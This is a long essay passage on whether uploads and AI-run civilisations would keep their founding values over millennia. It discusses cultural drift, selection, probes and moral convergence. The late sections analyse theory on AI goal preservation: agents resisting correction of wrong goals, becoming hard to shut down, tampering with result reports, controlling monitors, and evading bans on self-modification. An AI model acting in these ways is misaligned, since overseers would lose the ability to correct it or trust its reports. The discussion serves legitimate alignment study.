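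Hanson allows one clear exception, which is life itself. If every species became less adaptable as it evolved, life would have lost its ability to adapt long ago, yet some generalist species have kept theirs through many changes. He infers that any system that lasts for aeons must have some level that does not rot, and guesses that evolution has continually given up a lot to maintain one. His objection to lock-in is therefore largely that preventing rot takes so much sacrifice, which a dominant institution with no competitors might be able to sustain.

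Rot also differs from value drift. On Hanson's own account, a feature becomes harder to change over time when many other parts depend on it. If an AI-run government builds its laws, courts and weapons controls around a founding principle, rot should entrench that principle until someone replaces the whole system. A forecaster should therefore expect long periods of rigidity and occasional sudden breaks.

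The founders' values are most at risk when a civilisation replaces its old software. An account on Simon Willison's weblog describes a typical replacement project in which the team finds that nobody fully understands what the old system does. Under pressure to deliver, the team launches a new system that handles only a few of the old one's functions, and both stay in use. A civilisation that rebuilt its government this way might leave out a commitment because nobody remembered it was in the old code. It might also end up with two governments following different instructions.

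A clean copy would protect against part of this, but it would also bring back the original's limitations. A web server restored from 1995, for example, would be little use on today's Internet. Hanson also doubts that designers could keep an AGI's values in a separate module while the rest of it adapts. Founders who stored whole minds as judges would avoid that problem, but the judges would need longer and longer briefings as the world changed.

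### Cultural drift

A society's norms could change even if every mind in it worked perfectly. Hanson states this worry most fully in *Our Big Oops*. Human groups copy useful behaviour from one another, and groups with better customs tend to survive and spread. Hanson compares this process to steering a car, where the driver must correct well enough for the speed and the bends in the road. In culture, variety among groups and selection between them provide the correction. They must keep up with both environmental change and internal drift, which is change that arises within a culture for reasons unrelated to its survival.

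Three hundred years ago, the world had hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures that resisted change. Famine, war and disease were frequent, so neighbours soon replaced a culture that adopted harmful customs. Today the world economy doubles in less than 20 years, and people admire activists who push for large cultural changes. Hanson thinks most of the old cultures have merged into one dominated by a global elite, and that cultures hardly ever die any more. He is talking about norms and marks of status, which one person cannot easily change. He sees record innovation in technology and business methods, where individuals can experiment freely.

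His main evidence is falling fertility, which he expects to shrink the population and eventually halt innovation. He also cites rising mental illness, excessive regulation and other trends. Each could have its own causes, and he presents the connection as plausible rather than proven. Another reader found his definition of cultural drift fuzzy. The concept also differs from value drift because it measures change by its effect on survival, not by whether earlier people would have endorsed it. For example, ancestors might approve of a custom that reduces the birth rate and be appalled by one that raises it.

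In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson applies the theory to uploads and human-level AI. If people make digital minds in their own image, those minds will take their norms from the culture around them. Like humans, they will probably be reluctant to change but admire those who bring change about, so he sees no reason to expect a very different natural rate of internal drift. But he thinks their economy might double every few months or faster, and he expects all kinds of change to speed up with it.

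Suppose, for illustration, that a society's values change by about the same amount each time its economy doubles. Fifty doublings take a thousand years if the economy doubles every 20 years, but only twelve and a half years if it doubles every three months. In that time, a ship at 99% of the speed of light would travel about 12 light years, so the government that sent it could change beyond recognition early in a long voyage.

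This pace could not last for the whole voyage. After about 270 doublings, which would take less than 70 years, the economy would have grown by a factor larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Unless economic value can grow without material limit, growth would have to slow, and so would the drift that came with it. Drift that did not depend on growth, such as changes in fashion or belief, could continue.

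Hanson suggests that digital minds might cure cultural drift, provided that humans let them form their own cultures. If humans keep them under tight control, he expects the drift to continue until the digital minds revolt. He also expects much stronger selection among digital minds. People could copy workers faster than the economy grew, so wages would fall to subsistence level and groups with costly customs would fail. The effect on cultural variety is less clear, because cheap communication would make digital cultures more alike, but different groups might handle the move to digital life in different ways.

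### Fear of changed descendants

On this view, AI may speed up value change but doesn't introduce a new kind of change. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, makes this point against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his summary, they argue that knowing how evolution or training shaped a mind tells us little about what it will want in new circumstances. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, yet humans like ice cream, artificial sweeteners and sex with contraception. They argue that an AI's makers likewise can't predict what it will want once it is powerful, and that most of the things it could want would lead it to kill everyone.

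Hanson objects that the argument would condemn any descendants changed by selection or training, including biological ones. When some people told him that AI would change faster, he replied that human culture also changes values fairly quickly, and that he did not see why calendar time should matter more than the number of events the minds live through. Others told him that humans are less pliable than AI systems, but he thinks the difference is much smaller, since culture makes humans pliable too. He also doubts that training reveals nothing about what an AI will later want, or that people can influence AI only at the start.

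A commenter on Overcoming Bias, whom Hanson addressed as an author of the book, distinguished informed change from random change. An engineer who understands engines can change a design and still have a working engine, while random changes to the blueprint will ruin it. Hanson asked whether informed change would be any easier for human descendants than for AI. In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that Hanson is too quick to infer that AI systems that fit into a human economy would have roughly human values. Hanson also assumes that laws which protect humans would still work when AI systems held most of the military power.

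Hanson's comparison shows that refusing to build AI would not keep human values fixed, but it is less convincing as an argument that AI adds nothing new. Human children have human brains, so certain wants recur in every generation, whatever the parents believed. The makers of an AI system can give it wants that no human ever had, and may do so by accident.

Two commenters on a 2026 repost of Hanson's essay disagreed about how much a forecaster could have known. Falk Lieder argued that the taste for sweeteners was predictable, because evolution gives animals simple detectors for useful things such as energy-rich food, and these respond to anything similar enough, including things that did not exist when the detectors evolved. Erich Grunewald answered that no such reasoning would have predicted poetry, chess or monasteries. Both points seem right. Someone who knew the crew's motives in detail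 could expect its members to find substitutes for what they want, and could guess some of those substitutes, but would probably miss many of the pursuits that came to matter most to the crew.

Vague predictions are safer. In Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, which paraphrases several conversations Hanson held about AI, Hanson asks where someone who values a particular song should draw the line. She might accept losing the song if people still liked hip hop, or losing hip hop if they still liked music, or even losing music if they enjoyed something equally complex and skilful. He knows of no principle for choosing where to stop. A forecaster who predicts only that the crew will enjoy something complex is likely to be right, but the home government needs to know whether the crew will keep a treaty.

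### Whether drift would be bad

Hanson thinks people should let the values of digital minds change in much the same ways, and about as much, as human values would have changed without them. Lantz paraphrases him as comparing this to raising children, whom parents try to influence but also let choose for themselves. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz told Hanson that most people from the past would, after an initial shock, approve of much of the modern world. Hanson replied by naming changes that many of them would hate, such as the loss of their gods and of respect for elders. He added that arguments have seldom been an important cause of changes in values.

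Carlsmith argues that abolition was not value drift if Aristotle would have given up his defence of slavery after hearing the case against it. But Hanson says that reason has played little part in past changes, so he should expect people today to be horrified by future values even after full reflection. For Carlsmith, this gives anyone who cares about the future a reason to control it more. Hanson partly answers this in his review of MacAskill, where he says that a central power strong enough to regulate value change might itself cause a lock-in. This is a good reason to fear such control, but it does not make the uncontrolled outcome any better.

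Hanson also gives a reason to think deep values change less than history suggests. In a talk on Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism* page, he notes that decision theory treats values as fixed, which makes any drift sound alarming. He says that what people call their values is often "more shifty stuff", such as their faction's positions or the symbols they rally around. If so, much of the change in professed values over the centuries may not have changed what people ultimately want. Such changes would still matter to a home government, because people fight wars over factions and symbols.

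### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper offered a more general reason to doubt long-range forecasts. He opposed "historicism", the belief that scholars can discover laws of history and use them to predict its course. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) sets out his reasoning, which he summarised in 1957. Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict this growth by rational or scientific methods because nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, and that there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.

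McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he could not know how much farming would improve. Karl Marx faced an additional problem, because capitalists could read his account of capitalism's weaknesses and correct them. Similarly, if a home government published a forecast of its crew's behaviour, the crew could read it and act differently.

Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes the preface in which Popper limits his conclusion. He allows predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, and rules out historical forecasts only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome. His argument would largely not apply to a regime that had ended all inquiry, as happens in some versions of lock-in. He also claimed to have proved that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict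 "its own future results". This leaves open whether a more advanced civilisation could predict what a less advanced one will discover, since it may already have made the same discoveries.

Unpredictable knowledge does not by itself make goals unpredictable. People in 1800 could not have described antibiotics, but they could have predicted that people in 1950 would want to cure infections. Popper's premises lead to unpredictable goals only if learning also changes what people ultimately want. Sometimes it does, as when a crew that set out to serve a god comes to believe that no god exists, or when science abandons a concept on which a goal depends. How often this happens depends on the minds involved and cannot be deduced from Popper's premises.

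His argument is a stronger objection to forecasts of behaviour. The crew might keep all its original goals but discover a valuable use for something the home government owns, giving it a reason for conflict that neither side had foreseen. The argument also applies to predictions of lock-in, because anyone who says that an institution will last for a million years is also predicting that no one will discover a way to overthrow it. A dominant institution could suppress research by others, but its own researchers might make the discovery.

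### Values as a random walk

Some people who expect drift think values change step by step across a vast range of possibilities, with no tendency to return to where they began. Each change may look reasonable to the people who make it, even though the founders would have rejected the eventual result.

In a simple model of this drift, a society's values consist of 1,000 separate attitudes, and each moves one unit up or down at random every century. After ten centuries, a typical attitude has moved about 3.2 units, the square root of ten, and the society is about 100 units from where it began, the square root of 1,000 × 10. With so many attitudes, the distance hardly varies, so a forecaster could predict it to within a few units but would have almost no idea of the direction. If the crew and the people at home both drift this way, they end up about 141 units apart. Even if the crew's values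 never changed, the gap would still be about 100 units.

Even a weak pull back toward the starting values can limit this drift. Suppose each attitude also loses a fifth of its distance from the starting point every century, just before its next random step. The typical distance for one attitude then levels off at about 1.7 units, whereas without the pull it would be 10 units after 10,000 years.

Human nature may supply such a pull. In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson says that some cultural drift is a random walk, but some is predictable because people revert to inclinations that culture had suppressed. He suggests that wealth and peace are returning people to forager habits, with more leisure, travel and democracy and less religion and war. Uploads would keep these inclinations unless someone edited them out. An AI system would have them only if its training happened to instil them, and its makers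 might have to supply a different pull, such as regular comparison with a saved original.

Even if nothing pushes a society's values in a particular direction, they could drift at random until they happen to become locked in. From then on they would be easy to predict, but nobody could have said beforehand what they would be.

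## The case that competition or reflection decides the outcome

If values drift at random, no one can foresee where they will end up. Competition would give the change a direction (Darwinian convergence), and so would careful thought about what is worth wanting (convergence through reflection).

### Selection among uploads

Under selection, variants that survive and spread better become more common. Selection changes human values slowly, because a generation takes decades and children often reject their parents' beliefs. Hanson (1994) argued in *If Uploads Come First* that uploading would remove both obstacles. A factory could produce new uploads as fast as someone paid for the hardware, and each would start as a trained adult with exactly the original's values.

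Hanson gives the example of a contract lawyer who does not mind having copies of herself around and agrees to make one whenever the copy would find its life worth living. As long as lawyers earn more than the minimum she would accept, a new copy can borrow the price of its hardware, repay the loan from its wages and still be glad to exist. She therefore keeps copying herself until wages fall to that minimum, and lawyers who want more leave the profession. If she began as one of 1,000 lawyers and doubled her numbers every month, after 20 months there would be over a million of her, or 99.9% of the profession, and the profession's values would have changed even though no individual lawyer's had.

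Hanson expects the values of the few early uploads most willing to work for low wages to dominate an upload economy quite soon. After that, new differences in values would have to come from the way people change with age or under extreme conditions. An upload's copies would inherit any changes she had undergone before being copied. Investors could speed up the process by seeking out capable people with extreme or pliable values, who would be the most likely to repay their loans.

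Hanson argues that uploads who copied themselves for the sake of copying would be numerous for a while but would lose out in the long run, as would those who were reluctant to copy themselves. He expects selection to favour lineages that earn the highest long-term return on everything they own, including their skills and their rest. Their members would give up pleasures that did not raise that return, and would regard the end of a short-lived copy as little worse than forgetting a party. He thinks the wish to have children might be the hardest to lose, even though children would be a poor investment compared with adult copies.

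An outsider who accepted this account could predict that members of a mature upload economy will work hard, invest patiently and take good gambles. She could predict much less about their religion, their art or their loyalty to a distant home government, unless these affected their returns.

The account also assumes that uploads arrive before human-level AI. Hanson wrote that it was particularly hard to predict what would happen after AI became competitive or people learned to redesign minds. AI has since advanced much faster than brain emulation, so the period he describes may be short or may never come. AI systems could also compete and copy themselves, but the most successful might have values that no human shares.

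### How fast selection works

A small growth advantage takes a long time to matter if few minds have it. Suppose one lineage starts as a millionth of the population and grows 0.1% a year faster than the rest. To match the rest in size, it must grow a millionfold relative to them, which takes ln(1,000,000)/ln(1.001), or about 13,800 years.

| Yearly growth advantage | Years to draw level | Share of the population after 1,000 years |
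|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 138,000 | 1.1 in a million |
| 0.1% | 13,800 | 2.7 in a million |
| 1% | 1,390 | 2% |
| 10% | 145 | practically all |

A lineage that starts from such a small share needs an advantage of well over 1% a year to dominate within a millennium. Hanson's lawyer had a far larger advantage, because her number of copies doubled every month while her colleagues made none. Advantages of that size are plausible where copying is cheap and unrestricted, but much less so where a government licenses every copy.

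Selection also depends on differences that copies inherit. In a population with no new mutations, the average growth rate rises each year by the variance in growth rates among the lineages, a result that goes back to the biologist Ronald Fisher. If those rates have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, selection raises the average by about 0.1 percentage points in 1,000 years. If all the minds are and remain identical, the variance is zero and selection has no effect.

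A ship carries a fixed amount of hardware, so a crew member can multiply only by displacing others, and the crew can agree not to allow it. This gives a home government some protection during a voyage. Selection could act much more freely after arrival, when the settlers would have a whole planetary system to turn into computers and perhaps several settlements with no common authority.

Making every new worker from the same old file would also slow selection. Hanson suggests that uploads might become unable to learn after a few hundred or thousand subjective years, so employers would profit only from training copies made from younger backups. Employers would then discard the older workers' minds, including the values those workers had acquired.

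### Selection among colonies

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) applies similar reasoning to the settlement of space. In Hanson's model, each colony grows at a star for a time, then launches "seeds" towards other stars, and the first seed to land on an unoccupied star keeps it. He assumes that colonists' values differ or can change, that colonies are free to act on them, and that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star. He then asks what the colonists at the front of the expansion will be like after a very long time.

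Suppose every colony at the front launches 2,000 seeds and one in 1,000 survives the crossing, so each colony founds two more. Some colonists could then launch a little earlier, with fewer seeds, and still replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. Others could overtake them in the same way, until each colony at the front founded only one successor on average and nobody could go any faster without dying out.

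Hanson writes the number of successors each colony produces as *G* = *N*/*A*, where *N* is the number of seeds it launches and *A* is the number it must launch for one to survive. If successive colonies are a distance *x* and a time *T* apart, the colonisation front moves at the highest speed *x*/*T* for which *G* is at least 1. Enormous losses between stars offset the rapid growth at each star. The colonists also devote a large share of their resources to making seeds sturdy. If one ordinary seed in a trillion survives a crossing, one in a million would survive with twice the penetrating power, making each sturdier seed a million times as likely to survive.

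On this model, an outsider could predict in some detail how colonists at the front of the wave would behave without knowing who set out or why. Those colonists would care above all about staying at the front. Any who fell behind would, if they kept their ancestors' preferences, hurry to catch up rather than build lasting civilisations. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. He suggests that such a wave could have passed the Sun long ago, leaving the unused resources that astronomers see today. But astronomers would see the same thing if no colonists had ever come, so this observation gives the model little support.

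The model applies only after many generations, far from the starting point, so it has little bearing on a crew on its first voyage, whose values still depend mainly on who chose them. Most colonised space would also lie behind the front, and the model leaves out slower waves of colonists with very different preferences, which Hanson says is perhaps his most serious omission.

The number of generations exposed to selection also depends on the length of each voyage. *Space races*, a paper on how fast a civilisation could settle the universe, points out that Hanson's short hops allow many generations of selection, while long-range colonisation needs few. A lineage crossing 100,000 light years passes through 10,000 generations of colonies if each hop is 10 light years, but only 100 if each hop is 1,000 light years, like the crew's voyage.

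Some astronomers have argued that selection would instead favour peaceful or ethical colonists. Hanson quotes Carl Sagan and William Newman, who argued in 1983 that warlike civilisations destroy themselves soon after they invent sufficiently powerful weapons, so only peaceful ones would last long enough to colonise much of the Galaxy. Michael Papagiannis similarly expected the limits to material growth to leave a galaxy of "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations".

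These arguments are compatible with Hanson's if the two kinds of selection act at different times. While a civilisation lives on a single planet, one war could kill everyone, so self-restraint may be necessary for survival. Once it has independent colonies at many stars, a war at one leaves the others alive, and the fastest colonists gain the advantage that Hanson describes. The descendants of a peaceful civilisation could therefore be aggressive at the frontier.

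### Mutation in self-replicating probes

A self-replicating probe would land on an asteroid or moon, mine it for materials, build copies of itself and send them to other stars. Such probes are a simpler case than a crew of uploads, because their makers could give them a fixed program and no ability to question it. They could still change through errors in copying the program. Most errors would break the probe, but selection would favour any that made it reproduce faster, whether or not it still carried out its mission.

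Ellery (2022) reports in *Self-replicating probes are imminent* that Sagan and Newman thought other civilisations might avoid building such probes for fear of their dangers. He also describes a 2019 model by Forgan in which some probes mutated into predators that fed on the rest. The populations oscillated and then stabilised, and many of the prey survived.

Ellery answers that probes can check their copies exactly. Each could carry several copies of its program, protect them with the kind of error correction that would protect a stored mind, and keep the program read-only. He adds that evolution would have little time to act. If every probe built two others in each generation, 24 generations would produce 424 billion probes, enough to occupy the Galaxy.

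That figure is the time needed to build enough probes, not the time they need to cross the Galaxy. Ellery assumes journeys of about 100 years at a tenth of the speed of light, or 10 light years each. A lineage would therefore need about 10,000 generations to cross 100,000 light years. His case for exact checking still holds. If an undetected error entered only one copy in a trillion, building 424 billion probes would produce less than one faulty program on average.

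Keeping the program fixed limits a probe's ability to adapt, however. Ellery says that a probe needs considerable autonomy to cope with unfamiliar star systems, and that adaptability implies learning or evolution. Yet he would prevent uncontrolled behaviour by preventing learning. Exact copying is therefore a good safeguard for simple machines but a weak one for uploads and advanced AI systems, which would learn between copies. Ellery also suggests broadcasting new designs to probes already in place, which would let anyone able to forge a broadcast change the probes.

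Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, describes how faults could accumulate over generations of self-replicating probes even if every bit of their program stayed intact. A probe's machines make slightly inaccurate parts, and machines built from those parts are less accurate still. Biologists have studied the same possibility in ribosomes, which build a cell's proteins and themselves contain proteins made by other ribosomes. If ribosomes are accurate enough, the error rate stabilises. Otherwise it rises until the cell can no longer make working proteins, which biologists call an error catastrophe.

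In Kowald's illustrative model, each generation of probes works 5% less well than the one before, and a probe that works only 10% as well as the first cannot reproduce. The stars are 5 light years apart, the probes travel at 1% of the speed of light, and the first replication takes 500 years. Replication slows as quality falls, so the probes cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years but take 114,000 years to cover the next 100. They never get beyond 225 light years, a distance they would cover in 45,000 years without the loss of quality.

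Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe accurate enough to avoid this fate, but he thinks nobody would want to. Greater accuracy takes time and equipment, and people who live for a few thousand years at most have little interest in probes that arrive long after they die. Ellery replies that greater fidelity would prevent the catastrophe, but his proposed codes protect the program and not the parts. Kowald's assumption about lifespans seems easier to dispute, because uploads with backups might live much longer than he allows and want probes that work indefinitely. Their probes could keep tools accurate by checking them against something that does not wear out, such as the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom.

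Other physical limits could stop probes first. *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Centauri Dreams, 2026) suggests that the main difficulties are making every necessary material without supplies from Earth and stopping materials from ageing over journeys of 10,000 years or more. If either this or Kowald's argument is right, a home government should worry less about probes that return with new goals than about probes that stop working.

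### Copying the winning strategy

Selection removes only values that affect growth. Minds with very different aims might all see which strategy wins and adopt it, each planning to use what it gains for its own ends. This is called the strategy-stealing argument, after a proof in game theory. In a game such as Hex, the second player cannot have a strategy that guarantees a win, because the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy.

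Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), a blog by Carl Shulman, describes a hypothetical case in which two neighbouring civilisations start to colonise an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians' share of the universe depends largely on how much their concern for happiness slows them down.

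Devoting some effort to happy lives may slow an expanding civilisation very little. Suppose the Locusts put all their effort into expansion, while the Eudaimonians devote 1% of theirs to happy lives along the way. Both make hops of 10 light years at a tenth of the speed of light, but the Locusts need 10 years at each star to build their next ships and the Eudaimonians need 10.1. After 100,000 years, the Locusts are only about 8 light years ahead, less than one hop. The Eudaimonians would hold almost half the settled stars, and once the expansion ended they could devote all of them to happy lives.

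But some values do not allow this kind of delay. A person who wants leisure now cannot get it by working for the next 100,000 years. Someone who thinks it wrong to create a worker and shut her down a week later cannot copy a rival who does so routinely. Even a 1% cost could be ruinous in an upload economy where wages barely cover survival. Competition would therefore still favour patience and a lack of scruples, even if it did not change people's distant goals.

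The Eudaimonians must also keep their original purpose as they expand. Their lineage passes through about 900 generations of colonies in 100,000 years. If each generation had a 0.1% chance of coming to value expansion for its own sake, only about 40% of lineages would still intend to make anyone happy by the end of that period. Strategy-stealing therefore depends on values staying stable, which selection was supposed to make irrelevant.

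If this argument works, an outsider could predict that surviving civilisations will expand quickly, but not what they will do afterwards. Eudaimonians and Locusts would behave almost identically during the expansion, so seeing a colony grow at full speed would tell an observer little about whether to trust it.

### Stopping the race

All these forecasts assume that nobody can stop the competition. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, says that the kinds of descendants who prevail will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate. Genes coordinate within a body and creatures within a tribe, but on larger scales they compete with little coordination, and biologists can predict the results from physical limits and selection. A government that controlled all settlement could choose slow colonists or forbid copying, so a forecaster would need to know what that government wanted.

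A government would have to act early, because property rights are especially hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light, as Hanson pointed out in his 1998 paper. In his 1994 essay, he expected that a ban on uploading or copying would only delay the transition unless a world government or strong international agreements backed it, and that some people might evade even a worldwide ban. One colony that escaped control could restart the competition, as could contact with a civilisation that had never accepted the rules.

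The researcher Ben Garfinkel argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that no generation really chooses the future while strong competition or substantial random drift continues. For example, nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that increasingly complex states would follow. He thinks technological and economic change explains more of this history than changes in values do, because the available technology affects which societies emerge and last. He also suggests that random drift may matter more if selection weakens, so a power that ended competition would also need to keep its values stable to make its future predictable.

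### Convergence through reflection

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) defines moral realism as the view that there are objective facts about value, which are true whatever anyone thinks. A realist might expect wise minds to converge on these facts, as astronomers who start with different estimates of the distance to the Moon converge on the right figure. Each mind would start with its own mistakes and gradually find reasons to abandon them. A crew member, her twin at home and an AI system built by strangers might eventually agree about what is good.

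Even if moral realism is true, it will settle what uploaded minds and AI-run civilisations do only if minds can discover the moral facts, they care about them, and those who care have enough power to act on them. An AI system might work out correctly what is good and not want to bring it about, just as a historian can master the rules of a religion without following them. If moral realism and each of these three further conditions had a 70% chance of holding, given that the previous ones did, the chance of all four would be about 24%.

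People who reject moral realism can also expect some convergence. MacAskill suggests that an antirealist can replace the realist's idea of a correct moral view with the preferences she would have after some ideal process of reflection. These preferences could differ between people, but uploads might have similar ones because their minds all began as human brains. Realists and antirealists might therefore make much the same forecast for a crew of uploads. They would disagree more about two AI-run civilisations with unrelated origins, because only a realist would have a general reason to expect the two civilisations to agree.

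In "Convergence and Compromise", part of *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that future people are unlikely to converge on a truly flourishing future. They compare reaching such a future to sailing to a small island, which takes good navigation. MacAskill thinks that if humanity survives this century, the future will probably be less than 10% as good as the best that people could feasibly achieve.

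If only a few possible futures are good, people are unlikely to reach one by luck, but they could still reach one if they knew what to aim for. The case against convergence therefore depends on whether reflection would lead people to the same aim, and there are several reasons to doubt that it would. The order in which people hear arguments may affect their conclusions. A regime may fix its values before anyone has finished thinking. Societies that take time to reflect may lose ground to those that don't. Past moral agreement is weak evidence either way, because societies that trade and talk may come to agree without getting any closer to the truth.

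MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider the case where only some people find the right moral view. Those people might still get most of what they want by trading with everyone else. They could also try to impose their view by force, but MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason why people with the correct moral views would be more likely to win. If they are right, a civilisation that found the correct view through reflection would have no advantage in such a contest and could lose to one that never reflected.

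Convergence would also be of limited help to a forecaster, because someone who has not finished reflecting does not yet know where reflection leads. MacAskill advises acting as though people have almost no idea what the best futures would look like. A home government could reasonably predict that its crew would become wiser without knowing how a wiser crew would treat it. The crew might keep following their instructions or conclude that the government had no right to give them.

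Two civilisations that had both finished reflecting could each learn what the other ultimately wanted by examining their own values, without waiting for a message to arrive. A crew run so slowly that it had had little time to think could not do this.

Nobody knows how long such reflection would take, but a home government could look for signs of convergence before sending anyone. It could ask groups with very different starting values to reflect for a long time without contact, and compare their conclusions. Agreement among human groups might only show that human brains are alike, so the test would be more informative if it included AI systems trained in unrelated ways. If even those agreed, the government would have some reason to expect its crew to reach the same view. If they disagreed, it would at least have seen some of the conclusions that careful reflection can lead to.

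## Whether an AI system can keep learning without its goals changing

An AI system that governed for thousands of years would have to keep learning, if only to cope with events its makers never imagined. Lock-in requires that this learning not change the system's goals, and Hanson doubts that designers could isolate an AI's values while the rest of it adapts. Theorists have asked what an ideal reasoner would do if it could change its own goals. More recently, experimenters have begun to test whether real AI systems keep to a goal during long tasks.

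### Why an agent would protect its goals

Suppose a robot wants only to play chess, and someone offers to make it want to play checkers too. The robot would refuse, because it judges the offer by what it wants now, and time spent on checkers would leave less for chess. This example comes from *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013). The computer scientist Omohundro (2007) had already argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all self-improving AI systems would protect their goals from modification, whatever those goals were. He called this a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

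Omohundro (2009) pointed out in *AGI-08 Talk* that a faster learning method benefits a self-improving system for the rest of its existence, while a subtle mistake that alters its goals harms it for just as long. He therefore expected systems to study themselves closely before changing anything. He also thought that designers could not solve the problem by forbidding self-modification, because a capable system would treat the ban as an obstacle and might build a second program to do whatever it could not do itself.

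The philosopher Bostrom (2012) calls the same idea "goal-content integrity" in *The Superintelligent Will*. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. The argument covers only final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. Subgoals should change all the time as the agent learns. For example, the argument allows a crew that wants to settle a star system to plan to mine one moon and then switch to another on arrival.

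Omohundro and Bostrom both describe situations in which an agent would change even its final goals.

- An agent may need others to trust it. If potential partners can inspect its goals, it might gain by adopting a new final goal of keeping its promises and letting them check that it has done so. Similarly, an agent that makes itself want revenge, and shows its enemies that it does, may deter an attack.
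- An agent may be too weak to refuse. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* suggests that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated one would rather give up some of its goals than be destroyed.
- Storing or applying part of a goal may cost more than it is worth. An agent might then delete instructions for a situation that it never expects to meet.
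- An agent may want to have different wants, such as becoming more compassionate.

A home government has reason to worry about all four. A crew might meet a stronger power at the star and trade away some of its loyalties, or it might discard rules about later ships because it expects none to come. Either choice would be sensible by the crew's original values. An observer who knew those values could perhaps foresee the trade, but only if she also knew whom the crew would meet.

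The argument fits uploads less well. Bostrom observes that humans often let their values drift, perhaps because they do not know exactly what their values are. For example, people decide to have a child knowing they will come to care about it for its own sake, even if they do not much like children beforehand. He thinks an upload might inherit the motives of the person it was copied from, but warns that the copying process or later enhancement could easily corrupt them.

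### Three kinds of agent

Everything so far assumes that an agent judges the future by its present goals and understands what a change would do to it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, examined what happens when either assumption fails. In their model, a utility function gives each situation a score between 0 and 1. At every step, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. It tries to maximise the total

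*u*₁ + *γu*₂ + *γ*²*u*₃ + …

where each *u* is the score at one step and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less.

One of their examples is a chess-playing agent whose designer wants it to win games. The agent discovers a bug that would let it replace its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score. Suppose, for illustration, that it wins half its games when it tries and 2% when it does not, and that each game counts 10% less than the one before. The weights from the next game onwards are 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so keeping its original goal is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5.

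| Kind of agent | How it judges the change | Value of keeping its goal | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have afterwards | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming it will go on acting as before | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, knowing that it will act differently | 5 | 0.2 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change and stops caring about chess. At worst, it then cares only about surviving to keep its perfect score, which could make it hard to shut down. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might make the change by accident. Only the realistic agent refuses, because it foresees that its future self would have no reason to win. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out acting optimally, all its later versions will also act optimally by the original goal.

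Hibbard had proved a related result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but he assumed that an agent changes itself only when it strictly gains by doing so. That condition alone keeps even an ignorant agent from changing, since it sees no gain either way. Everitt and colleagues showed without this condition that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes, however it breaks ties. Their result is a better guarantee for a system meant to last thousands of years, because an indifferent agent would have many chances to pick a harmful option in that time.

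The proof is of limited use for forecasting. Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by their original goals, because such agents are by definition ones that pursue those goals with full knowledge of the consequences. Nobody yet knows how to build one. The proof also assumes that the agent calculates perfectly, which matters over long periods. If an agent values each year 1% less than the year before, an event 1,000 years away has less than 1/20,000 of the weight of the same event today. A perfect calculator would still take account of it, but a real system with limited computing power might ignore it and allow a change that has no effect for centuries.

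The model leaves out changes that others make to the agent, and it allows the agent to deceive itself. A realistic chess agent would keep its goal of winning but might still tamper with the program that reports the results. Omohundro proposes defining the goal by what happens in the world rather than by a register in the machine that counts wins. Designers of an AI-run colony would have to get this right before it departs. If the colony's actual goal were "all monitors report peace", it could keep that goal unchanged for a million years and find it easier to control the monitors than to keep the peace.

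Keeping a goal can also conflict with learning. Everitt and colleagues give three cases in which a realistic agent would cause trouble:

- If its designers gave it the wrong goal, it will resist their attempts to correct it.
- If they built it to work out its goal gradually, it will want to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns what its goal should be, because its present goal judges every later version.
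- If they made it try unfamiliar actions in order to learn about the world, it may remove that habit, because experiments usually cost something by its present estimates.

A home government that wanted a crew of AI systems to become wiser about its instructions would therefore want the crew to accept some changes and refuse others. That is much harder to specify than this sort of stability, in which the crew refuses every change.

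### Goals that are mixed up with everything else

An agent can protect its goal only if it can identify which part of itself is the goal. Omohundro acknowledged that early designers might leave a system's goals implicit in a complicated algorithm. He thought the system would make them explicit, because later versions could not serve its present goals unless those goals were clear.

But making goals explicit may change them. Omohundro gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She could travel in circles forever, spending money on each trip. To stop, she has to drop one of the three preferences. If she drops the preference for Chicago over Memphis, Memphis becomes her first choice. If she drops one of the others, her first choice becomes New York or Chicago. Three identical copies of her could each resolve the conflict sensibly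 and end up wanting to live in three different cities.

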